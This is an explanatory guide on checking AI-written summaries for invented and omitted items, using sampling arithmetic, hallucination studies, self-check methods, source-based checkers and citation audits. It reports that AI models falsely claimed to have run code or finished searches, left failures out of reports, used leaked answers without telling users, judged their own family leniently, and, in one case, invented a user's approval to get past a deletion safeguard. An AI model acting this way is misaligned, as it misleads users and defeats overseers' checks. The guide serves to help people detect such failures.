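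Checking this way is more effective than reading the list and wondering what is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI models that check medical notes. They suggest that a model asked "is anything missing?" has nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text in the note. The models did better when they first listed the facts in the original conversation and then looked for each one in the note. People may not have the same weakness, since doctors in an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite caught omissions about as often as other errors. Still, a manager who goes through the complaints one by one doesn't have to remember what should be there.

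A user who doesn't check the records for items missing from the summary can miss most of the errors. Fox and colleagues report that omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors in three published audits of AI-written medical notes.

For a short file, the second direction takes almost no extra work. The manager ticks off each complaint after matching it to a line. At the end, 17 complaints have a tick, and the double charge, the kettle and the refund do not. This works only if the manager checks every line and gives an email that raises two problems two ticks. Otherwise, the manager could tick off an email because the list includes its late parcel, and miss that the list omits the double charge in the same email.

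Lawyers face the same task on a much larger scale. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search a huge collection for relevant documents, often with software that predicts which ones matter. To find out what the software missed, reviewers take a random sample of the documents it set aside. ACEDS's *There is no one-size-fits-all sample size appropriate for TAR validation*, from an association of specialists in electronic evidence, calls this an elusion test. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, a guide to one company's review software, describes the result as the "error rate of the discard pile":

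elusion rate = relevant documents in the discard pile ÷ all documents in the discard pile

Suppose an assistant goes through 10,000 emails and lists 500 as complaints. The manager checks 200 of the other 9,500 at random and finds two complaints, so the elusion rate, the share of unlisted emails that are complaints, is about 1%. At that rate, the assistant missed about 95 complaints. If all 500 emails on the list are complaints, its recall, the share of all complaints it found, is 500 ÷ 595, or 84%. The estimate is rough because finding two complaints in a sample of 200 is consistent with a total of anywhere from about a dozen missed complaints to more than 300.

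Recall will also be lower if some of the 500 are not complaints. If only 400 are, recall falls to 400 ÷ 495, or 81%. ACEDS warns that sampling only the discarded documents can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already classified.

### How many lines to check

A manager with a long list may have time to check only part of it. The arithmetic is easiest to see with the list of 20, of which three lines are invented. If the manager checks five lines at random, the check fails only when all three invented lines are among the 15 that remain. The chance of that is 15/20 for one invented line, then 14/19 for the next and 13/18 for the last:

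chance of finding none = 15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18 = 0.40

The manager will therefore find at least one invented line 60% of the time. Checking 10 lines raises this to 89%.

| Lines checked out of 20 | Finds the only invented line, if there is one | Finds at least one, if there are three | Finds all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 60% | 1% |
| 10 | 50% | 89% | 11% |
| 15 | 75% | 99% | 40% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

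The manager will probably discover that an unreliable list contains errors after checking a sample of 10 items, but will rarely find all of them. Sampling is therefore a poor way to correct the list.

Errors are harder to find when they are a smaller share of the list. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a guide for US government auditors, includes tables showing the probability that a sample will contain at least one error. If 10 lines in a list of 500 are wrong, checking 50 finds at least one error 65.5% of the time. If only five are wrong, the auditor has to check 225 lines to have a 95% chance of finding one.

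GAO calls this approach discovery sampling, and auditors use it to look for rare but serious problems such as fraud. They decide what error rate would be intolerable and how sure they want to be of finding at least one error if the rate is that high, then look up the sample size in the tables. If they find an error, they stop sampling and may review every item. *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling* explains that auditors normally expect to find nothing wrong, so a single defect often triggers some action. The manager can likewise check all 20 lines as soon as one turns out to be invented.

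The calculations assume that lines are picked at random, not taken from the top of the list. If the model invented lines 18, 19 and 20 to reach the requested number, a manager who starts at the top could check 17 lines without finding an invented one. One simple method in GAO's guide is to pick a random starting point and then take lines at a regular interval. To check five lines out of 20, the manager would pick a random number from 1 to 4, start at that line and check every fourth line from there. This method can produce an unrepresentative sample if the list has a repeating pattern, such as a payroll on which every 25th employee is a supervisor.

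A manager may also want to check the lines that matter most, such as any that mention an injury or a large refund. GAO recommends something similar for high-value items. But the important lines may be more or less reliable than the others, so the manager should estimate the overall error rate from the random sample.

The same arithmetic applies to omissions. If the manager picks five complaints at random from the file and looks for them in the list, the chance of finding at least one of the three omissions is again 60%.

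### What a clean sample shows

Finding no errors is reassuring, but less so than it feels. If a proportion p of lines is invented, the chance that n random checks all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, as long as the sample is a small part of the list. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a result close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three:

highest plausible error rate after n clean checks ≈ 3 ÷ n

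After 50 clean checks, up to about 6% of the lines could still be invented, at 95% confidence. If the rate were higher than that, a sample of 50 would come back clean less than 5% of the time. In a list of 5,000 lines, 6% would be 300 invented complaints. The manager would need 300 clean checks to lower the limit to 1%.

In the GPT-4o study, for example, all 21 quotations checked were genuine, which shows that models don't always invent quotations. But even if the researcher chose them at random, the error rate could still be as high as about 14% by the rule of three, or nearly 40 of the 273.

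The rule is too rough for very small samples, so for the manager's 20 lines it is better to count the possibilities directly. If five lines are checked and all are clean, the list could still contain eight invented lines, because a list with that many would pass about 5% of the time. After ten clean checks, it could still contain three invented lines.

A clean sample from this week's list doesn't show that next week's list will be accurate, because the file may not upload next week.

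### Testing the assistant with a planted record

Some users test the assistant instead of checking the summary. They might add a distinctive complaint to the file, such as one about a musical umbrella that plays only sea shanties, and see whether it appears in the list.

If the umbrella doesn't appear in the summary, the assistant either didn't read that part of the file or left out a record that it should have included. If it does appear, the assistant received the new version of the file and used at least one record from it.

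That is weak evidence about the cracked kettle. An assistant that leaves out three in every 20 complaints will still pass the test 85% of the time if it treats the umbrella like any other complaint.

The umbrella may also be easier to notice than a real complaint. When Parekh and colleagues gave Gemini smaller batches, it found nine of 12 absurd insertions, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain", but only six of 12 plausible changes that reversed a claim's meaning. These numbers are small, and Gemini was looking for errors rather than listing complaints, but the difference is in the expected direction.

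Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) gives mixed evidence on the same point. Chroma, which makes search software for AI systems, hid facts in long texts and asked 18 models about them. In a collection of essays, the models were better at finding a fact on an unrelated topic than one that blended in, but in a collection of research papers there was hardly any difference. The report also notes that the usual version of this test mainly measures whether a model can match words in the question to words in the text. A request for all the complaints gives a model few words to match.

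For a manager who can open the file, picking five of its 20 real records and looking for their lines in the summary is a better test than planting a fake record. A planted test would be more informative if the manager added several records in different places and made them as dull as the real ones, but the real records already meet both conditions. Using them also avoids leaving a fake record in the file for a colleague to find.

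### Asking about something that isn't there

Another test is to ask about a subject that the manager knows is absent from the records, for example "What did customers say about our gift wrapping?" The right answer is that nobody mentioned it.

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) asked 35 open-weight models many questions of this kind. Software generated the documents from a database, so Roig knew exactly what they contained. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model invented an answer 1.19% of the time, and the median model about 25% of the time.

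At that median rate, a model would pass a single test three times out of four, and three independent tests in a row 42% of the time. One correct answer about gift wrapping is therefore weak evidence that the assistant is reliable. An invented answer is much stronger evidence that it is unreliable, because it shows that this assistant will make up customer comments when working from this file.

The result also depends on how much text the model is given. GLM 4.6 invented answers about 7% of the time with 32,000 tokens and about 70% of the time with 200,000. A check using last week's complaints could therefore miss errors that the assistant would make with a full year of them.

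Finding real facts and not inventing others are also separate abilities. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of questions about facts in a single document, but made up answers to 53% of questions about things that weren't there. So an assistant could include the planted umbrella and still invent the torn coat.

A question about gift wrapping is also less likely to make a model invent items than a request for exactly 20 complaints, so an assistant could answer it correctly and still add made-up complaints to the list.

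### How much checking is worth it

For a file as small as the manager's, the best check is to read all of it. Twenty complaints of 100 words each take about 10 minutes to read at 200 words a minute, and the manager then knows what every customer wrote. Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes, so checking the list's 20 lines that way would take 40 minutes. Searching a file that is already open takes perhaps 30 seconds a line, which also adds up to 10 minutes, and it still wouldn't find every omission.

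Reading 500 complaints of the same length takes more than four hours, while 50 searches take 25 minutes. Sampling makes sense at that size, and an automatic checker may too, although it will also make mistakes.

How much to check also depends on what the summary is for. If the manager only wants to know whether delivery is a bigger problem than product quality, a few wrong lines probably won't change the answer. A council that publishes residents' comments should look up every quotation, because even one invented comment misrepresents the public, and quotations are the easiest thing to search for.

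It makes sense to open the record behind an item, or a better source, before acting on it. The traveler who received the flight summary was about to act on the false departure time and had even looked into compensation. The article recommends relying on the airline's own app or booking page, which opens quickly and would also show any real change made after the email.

The manager will discover some invented complaints just by acting on the list. For example, a manager who tries to apologize for the torn coat lining will find that no such customer exists. But nobody will think to write to the customer with the cracked kettle, because that complaint isn't on the list. A manager with time for only one deliberate check should therefore start from the file and look for complaints missing from the list.

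Illingworth has heard the objection that checking cancels out the time the tool saved, and replies that a reputation is worth a few minutes. But when checking a summary properly takes as long as reading the records, the objection is correct, and the user may as well read the records instead.

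## Can the assistant or another program find the invented items?

A manager who doubts the line about the torn coat may ask the assistant whether the complaint is real instead of checking the file. This is quick, but the answer is weak evidence. For example, Gemini confirmed to Chad Olson that its error was a privacy breach, when it had actually invented the emails.

Other programs can do better than the assistant. Some ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers, and others check each line against the records. They all miss some invented items and flag some real complaints as invented, so someone still has to open records, though far fewer.

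### Why an apology is not evidence

Suppose the manager writes, "You made up the coat, didn't you?" The model generates its reply the same way it generated the list, one likely token after another, and an apology is a very likely reply to an accusation. If the complaints are still in its context window, the model may check them for a coat first, or it may apologize without checking. The manager can't tell from the reply which happened.

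An apology is informative only if the assistant apologizes more often for invented lines than for real ones. Three of the 20 lines are invented, so a line picked at random has a 15% chance of being one of them. Suppose that, when challenged, the assistant apologizes for 90% of invented lines and 80% of real ones. After an apology:

chance that the line is invented = (0.15 × 0.9) ÷ (0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.8) = 17%

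The apology raised the chance by two percentage points. If the assistant apologized for only 5% of real lines, the chance would be 76%, and asking would be worthwhile. The manager can get a rough idea of which kind of assistant this is by challenging a line they have already matched to a complaint. If it apologizes for that line too, its apology for the coat means very little.

### False claims of finished work

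Assistants also describe their own work without being asked. A summary may open with "I reviewed all 20 complaints", but the model wrote that sentence the same way as the rest, so it may not be an accurate record of what happened.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a chat in which an early version of the model had no tools for running code. The model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game, proposed two strategies and reported that the second one won decisively "in my runs", although it had run no code. Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos 5 describes a case in which that model had instructions to search a knowledge base exhaustively. It made one tool call, declared that no relevant papers existed and stopped.

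Anthropic has measured this kind of behavior in several ways. In one test, an automatic classifier flagged training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. Another used records of coding work with obvious failures, such as tests that did not pass or missing features. Researchers put each record into the model's context as if the work were its own, then asked for a summary, sometimes adding that the work looked great. A summary that left out the failures counted as dishonest.

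Two more tests involved leaked answers. In one, the model worked with internal company data, and some of its instructions told it to report any leak it saw. In the other, the solution to a coding task was in the files, and the researchers counted how often the model used it without telling the user.

| What counted as a failure | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The final report contradicted the model's actions | Mythos 5.1 | 0.18% |
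| The summary did not mention failures in the coding work | Fable 5 | 4.6% |
| The model saw a leak and did not report it, despite instructions to do so | Mythos 5 | About 25% |
| The model used a leaked answer without telling the user | Mythos 5.1 | 70.1% |

The second rate comes from the agency Digital Applied (2026), which puts the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 65.2% on the same test.

The lowest and highest rates differ by a factor of almost 400, mostly because the tests count different things. The classifier behind the 0.18% flags only clear-cut contradictions, so it probably misses milder ones. The test in the last row counts a report as a failure if it never mentions where an answer came from, even though that omission contradicts nothing. The manager should worry about both contradictions and omissions, because an assistant that skipped half the file without saying so could pass the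 first test.

Newer models have generally improved. On training tasks the models shared, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison, and between 0.16% and 0.30% for the newer ones. But Mythos 5 was slightly more likely than the earlier Opus 4.8 to leave failures out of its coding summaries. Anthropic notes that the records in that test were shorter than those of similar failures in real use.

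An honest report can still be easy to misread. In another test, two of 42 records had no age, and an existing script counted both people as zero years old. Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation and told the user. Mythos 5 mentioned that the zeros lowered the figures, but it kept them and called them a "convention", so a busy reader could easily miss the warning.

Anthropic also ran about 4,100 simulated sessions in which one model probed another. Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files, tool results and earlier messages significantly less than previous models, and it made fewer false claims to have finished a task. But a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that signs of test awareness inside the model were linked to a specific choice it made in 43% of sessions with the later Mythos 5.2, up from 35%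 for Mythos 5.1. The post argues that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behavior. Until Anthropic explains that effect, the audit is better evidence for comparing models than for predicting what one will do with a real complaints file.

### Training a model to confess

A developer can also train a model to report its own failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking writes a second text, called a confession, after its normal answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts.

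During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the main answer's score, so the model isn't penalized for admitting to a shortcut. If a single score covered both the answer and the confession, a model might score higher by hiding a gap than by mentioning it.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but got the lengths wrong; the first, marked "(12)", has 11 words. The model acknowledged in its confession that it had not met the requirement. Similarly, the manager's list is numbered to 20, but that doesn't show that it contains 20 real complaints.

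On tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which it did nothing wrong, so it doesn't show what share of failures went unconfessed. That share would be 8.8% if the model broke an instruction in half of the cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them. It is probably nearer 8.8%, because the tests were designed to provoke failures.

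OpenAI found that almost all of the misses occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't detect its own mistake. A model that summarizes complaints can't report the torn coat as invented if nothing in the model distinguishes it from the real ones.

Some evidence suggests that a model can register that it is inventing something as it writes. Anthropic uses a tool that translates activity inside a model into short descriptions. While Mythos 5.1 was reporting its imaginary game results, one description included the words "never actually ran it in the session". When Mythos 5 described an image that a placeholder had replaced, the descriptions repeatedly referred to fabrication. But Anthropic warns that the tool can itself hallucinate. The researchers also applied it mainly to sessions that other monitoring had already flagged, so these cases don't show how often models register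 their inventions.

In such cases, a direct question may help. In the test with leaked company data, Claude models usually admitted seeing the leak when asked about it specifically in a follow-up message. But when their instructions described using leaked data as "cheating", all of them became less likely to mention it in their final explanation. The manager may therefore learn more from a neutral question, such as "Which lines can't you match to a complaint?", than from an accusation. The manager can then look up the lines the assistant names first. The other lines are no more trustworthy than before, especially since OpenAI's confession method was an early experiment and an ordinary assistant may not have had such training.

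### Asking again and comparing

Guesses tend to change from one attempt to the next. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so even a user who didn't know the right date would have had reason to doubt them.

SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for invented facts by comparing a model's responses to the same prompt. They had GPT-3 write passages about people with Wikipedia entries, then generated 20 more passages about each person from the same prompt. A program scored each sentence in the first passage by how well the other 20 agreed with it. Facts the model had learned tended to recur, while invented ones tended to vary. The method doesn't need a source or access to the model's internals.

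Comparing answers is harder when the wording changes, because "the kettle arrived cracked" and "there was a crack in my new kettle" mean the same thing. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues addressed this in *Nature* in 2024. Their method collects several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. In its simplest form:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

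Here p is the share of answers in a group, and Σ means adding the results for all the groups. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. Suppose the manager asks ten times what the eighteenth complaint was about. If the answers fall into five groups of two, the entropy is 2.32. If nine describe a cracked kettle and one describes a lamp, it is 0.47. If all ten describe a torn coat lining, it is zero, the lowest possible value, even though nobody made that complaint.

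Farquhar and colleagues say their method is meant to detect wrong answers that change arbitrarily between attempts, and doesn't cover errors that a model makes consistently.

The same invented complaints could well recur from list to list, because a model tends to fill gaps with typical complaints, and the same ones are typical each time. If an invented complaint has a fixed probability q of appearing in each new list, and the lists are independent, it will appear in all of the next four with probability q⁴.

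| Chance of appearing in each new list | Chance of appearing in all of the next four |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 95% | 81% |

Repeating the request will usually expose an odd invention, but a rude courier is such a common complaint that the model may invent it again. Real complaints can also look invented, as the cracked kettle would if the model included it in only half of its lists.

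That same inconsistency makes repetition useful for finding omissions. A complaint that appears in half of the lists has a 97% chance of appearing in at least one of five. The manager can combine the lists and look up every line missing from any of them. Each attempt should start in a new conversation, so that the model can't copy its earlier list. The manager can also shuffle the complaints each time, in case the model is missing some because of their position.

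Repeating the request doesn't help if the file never uploaded, because all five lists would be invented and late parcels would probably appear in every one.

### Checking each claim against the source

A source-based checker compares the summary with the records. Some give a single score for the whole text, as Vectara's HHEM does, but that doesn't show the manager which line to look up. A claim-by-claim checker usually works in three steps:

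1. It splits the summary into separate claims. "A customer waited 12 days for a lamp and wants a refund" becomes one claim about the delay and another about the refund.
2. It searches the source for passages that bear on each claim.
3. It tests whether those passages support the claim, usually with a language model.

Each step can introduce mistakes. If the first step separates the refund from the lamp, the checker may find another customer who wanted a refund and approve the claim. It may also approve a merged line about a cracked lamp if it reads the lamp and kettle complaints together.

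The search can fail too. If a customer wrote that the kettle "has split down one side", a checker that searches for "cracked" may flag a real complaint as invented. In the last step, the model may have the right passage and still misread it, for example by missing the difference between 12 days and 21.

*FaithLens*, released in December 2025, is designed to make the verdicts easier to assess by giving an explanation with each one. It is relatively small, with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), but its developers reported that it outperformed larger models, including OpenAI's o3, on a set of 12 tasks. An explanation such as "no complaint mentions a coat" gives the manager something specific to search for. But the explanation is also model output and can be wrong in the same ways as the summary.

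Checking gets harder when a summary is produced in several stages. An assistant with 5,000 complaints might summarize each day's complaints, combine the daily summaries into weekly ones, and then write a report for the month. If the coat appears in the final report, comparing the report with the 5,000 complaints may show that none of them supports it, but not which stage added it.

Microsoft's *VeriTrail* (2025) checks the intermediate texts as well. It looks for support for a claim in the texts used to write the final report, then works back through the earlier stages toward the original records. If the claim is true, this produces a trail of evidence from the report to the complaint. If it isn't, the trail shows the stage where the claim was probably introduced. For example, Tuesday's summary might mention the coat when none of Tuesday's complaints do. This method requires the software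 to save every intermediate summary, which an ordinary chat assistant may not do.

All of these checkers start from claims in the summary, so they can't detect that the kettle is missing. To do that, a program has to check whether each complaint appears in the list, as a person would.

Anthropic ran a broader check on its own system card by giving Mythos 5 a nearly final draft of the section on the new model's behavior, along with many internal discussions, and asking whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate but noted some omissions, including two other incidents that outside testers had reported. Anthropic agreed with its broad conclusions and explained why it had left those incidents out. This is one favorable example, not a measured success rate, but it shows that a model can find omissions as well as errors when given the records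 and a specific request.

### When the checker is also a model

That review has an obvious weakness, because Mythos 5 was judging a document by its own developer about a closely related model. Mythos 5 also judged the 4,100 simulated sessions. A judge may favor a model from its own family or miss mistakes that it would make itself.

Anthropic tested the first possibility by having its models grade examples of unacceptable behavior, such as misleading answers. It told the grader either that Claude had written the text or that another company's model had. Mythos 5.1 graded the same text more leniently when told that Claude had written it. It was the first Claude model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind. The difference was only 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, so it would rarely change a verdict except near the pass mark.

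The experiment isolates the effect of the author's name. It doesn't measure whether a judge favors a familiar style or shares the author's blind spots. Shared blind spots seem more serious for summaries. If the assistant missed the kettle complaint because it was in the middle of a long file, a second copy of the same model could miss it for the same reason.

Using a different company's model reduces this risk, though the two models can still make similar mistakes. Changing the task may help more, because a checker that receives one claim and one complaint at a time has much less text in which to overlook something than an assistant that receives all 20 complaints at once.

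A checker's results can also differ from people's judgments for reasons other than a bias toward its own model family, as they did in the studies by Cheng and colleagues and by Williams. Before relying on a checker, a company should test it on summaries that people have already compared with the records. The test set needs plenty of true claims as well as invented ones, because a checker's false alarms can easily outnumber the inventions it correctly flags.

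### How many flags are right?

Suppose a long summary makes 1,000 claims and 20 of them are invented. A checker catches 80% of the invented claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones:

- invented claims flagged = 80% of 20 = 16
- true claims flagged = 10% of 980 = 98
- share of flags that are right = 16 ÷ (16 + 98) = 14%

The checker classifies about 90% of the claims correctly, but 86% of its flags are false alarms. The summary contains 49 true claims for every invented one, so even a modest error rate on the true claims produces many false alarms. The share of invented claims, called the base rate, matters as much as the checker's quality.

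| Invented claims per 1,000 | Share of true claims wrongly flagged | Total flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 114 | 14% |
| 20 | 5% | 65 | 25% |
| 20 | 1% | 26 | 62% |
| 150 | 10% | 205 | 59% |

In every row, the checker catches 80% of the inventions. The last row has the same share of invented lines as the manager's list, and most of the flags in that row are right. As assistants improve and inventions become rarer, a larger share of the flags from a checker of the same quality will be false alarms.

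The 114 flags are still useful. Checking the flagged claims at 30 seconds each takes about an hour and finds 16 invented items, whereas checking 114 claims at random would find two or three on average. The 886 unflagged claims still include four invented items, so they are not fully verified, but their error rate is about 0.5%, compared with 2% for all the claims.

The flags are much less suitable for automatic corrections. Software that deleted every flagged claim would remove 98 true claims along with 16 invented ones. In a list of customer complaints, losing that many real complaints would be much worse than keeping the invented ones.

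A second checker could review the flagged claims. If it had the same error rates as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would keep the flags on about 13 of the 16 inventions and 10 of the 98 true claims. More than half of the remaining flags would then be right, but about three more inventions would be missed. If the second checker is a copy of the first, it will probably repeat many of its mistakes, and the improvement will be smaller.

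The same arithmetic explains why Anthropic's classifier for false self-reports flags only clear-cut cases. At a rate of 0.18%, it would flag 180 of every 100,000 training episodes. A broader version that wrongly flagged 1% of honest episodes would add almost 1,000 false alarms, so the published rate would mostly measure the classifier's errors.

### When the source is missing or invented

A source-based checker can test only whether a claim agrees with the text it receives as the source. If the complaints file never uploaded, good software would stop and report that it has no source text. A checker that treats the whole conversation as its source might find the invented complaints in the assistant's earlier answer and approve them all.

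Fabrication is harder to detect when the model also creates the source, because a checker that looks for the source will find it. Some of the agents that Guo and colleagues tested wrote the missing file themselves. Anthropic looks for similar behavior in tasks that are impossible to complete as requested, such as forwarding an email that doesn't exist. The model should report that the email doesn't exist, but it might write one and send it, and a checker that later searched the sent mail would find it.

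Fable 5.1 got past a real safety check in much this way while Anthropic's staff were using it. The model was trying to delete something to free up computing power, and the software required the user's explicit approval. The model invented a quotation in which the user approved the deletion, and the check accepted it. A search of the user's own messages would have found no approval. Anthropic found this and similar ways around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored.

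The manager's checker has the same limit. It can confirm that the line about the torn coat matches a row in the complaints file, but not that a customer wrote that row. To check that, the manager has to look for the customer's original message in the shop's mailbox or order system.

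## Do a model's citations and quotations show where its claims came from?

A summary is much faster to check when each line cites its source. But a model that writes its own citations can also invent them, including complaint numbers, web links and quotations.

A citation that passes one test can still fail another.

| Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The line cites complaint 27, but the file has only 20 |
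| Does it contain the quoted words? | The line quotes complaint 11 as "the lining was torn", but those words are not there |
| Does it support the claim? | The line accurately quotes "arrived damaged" from complaint 11, but the customer meant a kettle |
| Did the model use it to write the claim? | A customer did report a late parcel, but the model guessed that someone would and then found a complaint to match |

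The manager can answer the first three questions by opening the file, but not the last one, because it is about what happened inside the model.

### Does the source exist?

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to open the links that 10 models and research agents gave in their answers. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the links did not work. Web pages often disappear, so the researchers looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted a dead link as invented if the archive had no copy of it, which was the case for 3% to 13% of all links.

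A Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent had the highest rate of invented links, at 13.3%. It gave about 113 links per report, so about 15 in each report were invented. The rate for OpenAI's research agent was 3.5%, and most of its dead links had once worked.

These figures are approximate because a real page that the archive never saved also counts as invented. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the same categories to chats with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek that 613 people had donated. Only 1% to 2% of the cited links appeared to be invented, and some of those had come from the search results the model received. A search engine would rarely return a page that never existed, so some of these links may have led to real pages.

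Invented links are also fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them replace any that failed. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, partly because some sites block automated visits.

A working link can still lead to the wrong source. In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. According to the center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited 115 of its 200 excerpts to the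 wrong source, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages.

Those results are especially poor because the researchers had picked excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. Some publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites, but the tools could have reported that they couldn't find the article. ChatGPT was wrong 134 times and never declined to answer. The test covered early 2025 products, and few people use a chatbot to identify an excerpt. It is better evidence about how well chatbots name a source than about how accurate their ordinary answers are, although sourcing was also the most common problem in the EBU and BBC study of news questions.

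### Invented quotations

AI models can fabricate quotations, which seem to be stronger evidence than links because they present the source's own words. In the study by Jowsey and colleagues, more than half of the quotations that Copilot attributed to health research data did not appear in the data. The study's averages imply about 58 quotations in total, of which 33 were fabricated. One of the five outputs contained 14 quotations, all genuine, so about three-quarters of the quotations in the other four were fabricated. A few accurate quotations from one file are therefore little reason to trust those from another.

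One fabricated quotation began "Workforce immigration is identified as an existential issue, especially for Scotland". It reads like a report rather than speech. Jowsey and colleagues thought it might combine several statements, but couldn't find any that it was based on. The model may have written a summary and put it in quotation marks.

The prompt may have encouraged this, because it asked for four to eight themes and for quotations to support each one. In *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, which found no fabricated quotations in its sample, the model instead picked a quotation for each label at the first stage of the analysis. The studies also used different models, so the procedure may not explain the difference in results. But it takes the manager no extra effort to ask for the customers' words before the summary.

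*Evaluating Microsoft Copilot in Qualitative Health Research* compared Copilot's analysis of six interviews with a manual one. Copilot also rephrased some genuine passages that it should have copied word for word, though it preserved their essential meaning. This is less serious than inventing a customer, but it matters if the manager plans to quote the complaint back to the person who wrote it.

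The cause of an invented quotation can be hard to establish. One forum user described asking ChatGPT for quotations from a long PDF and getting only made-up ones. When the user asked for real quotations, ChatGPT invented more. The user thought this was close to lying because the quotations suited the request so well.

Others in the discussion suspected that ChatGPT had failed to extract the text from the PDF, which was a scan. When one of them tried the same file, the free version of ChatGPT replied that it couldn't read it. A paid version gave two short quotations that were in the document, but its reasoning showed that it had failed to read the scan and had found the article's text on the web.

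Faulty text recognition would explain why the model had nothing to copy, but not why it presented invented text as quotations instead of reporting the problem. A model that fills gaps with likely text will naturally produce the kind of quotations the user wanted, so their fit with the request isn't evidence that the model lied.

### Does the source support the claim?

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures that have become standard:

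- citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ all statements
- citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Suppose a short summary of the manager's file has four lines.

| Line | Complaints cited | Do they support the line? |
|---|---|---|
| A parcel came a week late | 3 | Yes |
| A lamp took 12 days and the customer wants a refund | 5 and 8 | Yes, together |
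| A coat had a torn lining | 11 | No, complaint 11 is about a kettle |
| A courier was rude | None | No |

Two of the four lines have full support, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the four citations help support their line, so citation precision is 75%. Two of those three are complaint 5, in which the customer reports the delay, and complaint 8, in which the same customer asks for a refund. Neither supports the whole line alone, but both count because together they do.

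The measures work best as a pair. If the manager's original list of 20 lines cited all 20 complaints after every line, the 17 real lines would be fully supported and citation recall would be 85%. But if each real line matched one complaint, only 17 of the 400 citations would be useful, so precision would be about 4%. Despite its name, citation recall doesn't detect omissions, so a list that leaves out the kettle can still score 100% on both measures.

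Liu and colleagues had people judge answers from four early AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The engines with more accurate citations tended to give answers that people found less useful, perhaps because those engines copied sentences from web pages whether or not the sentences were relevant. This pattern is weak evidence because the study covered only four engines.

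Those products are now very old, but newer models still often cite pages that don't support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with citations and used a model to judge them. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the citations led to a page on the right topic. Yet the cited page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. Confirming that a link opens a page on the right topic therefore does little to verify the claim.

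More searching made the problem worse. As the limit on tool calls rose from two to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models confuse facts when they have to combine information from many pages.

The scoring may account for part of the drop. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even if the citation belongs only to the last one. It also checks each source separately, so the line about the lamp would fail against both complaint 5 and complaint 8. Reports that draw on more pages could well contain more sentences like that.

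Amani and colleagues avoided some of these problems by looking for support in several places. They split each answer into claims and checked each claim against the page cited right after it, then against the other pages the answer cited, and finally against search results that the model had received but not cited. On a sample, their automatic judgments matched human judgments 93% of the time.

Only 30% to 46% of claims matched the citation next to them. Many of the rest matched another page cited in the same answer. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims matched only a page not cited in the answer. At least 15% to 20% did not match anything the model had found.

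A bad citation therefore doesn't prove that a claim was invented. Suppose that 40% of claims match the nearest citation and 18% match no page. If a claim doesn't match the nearest citation, the chance that it has no source rises from 18% to 30% (18 ÷ 60), so it makes sense to search for the claim elsewhere before deleting it. If complaint 11 turns out to be about a kettle, the manager still has to look for a coat in the other 19 complaints.

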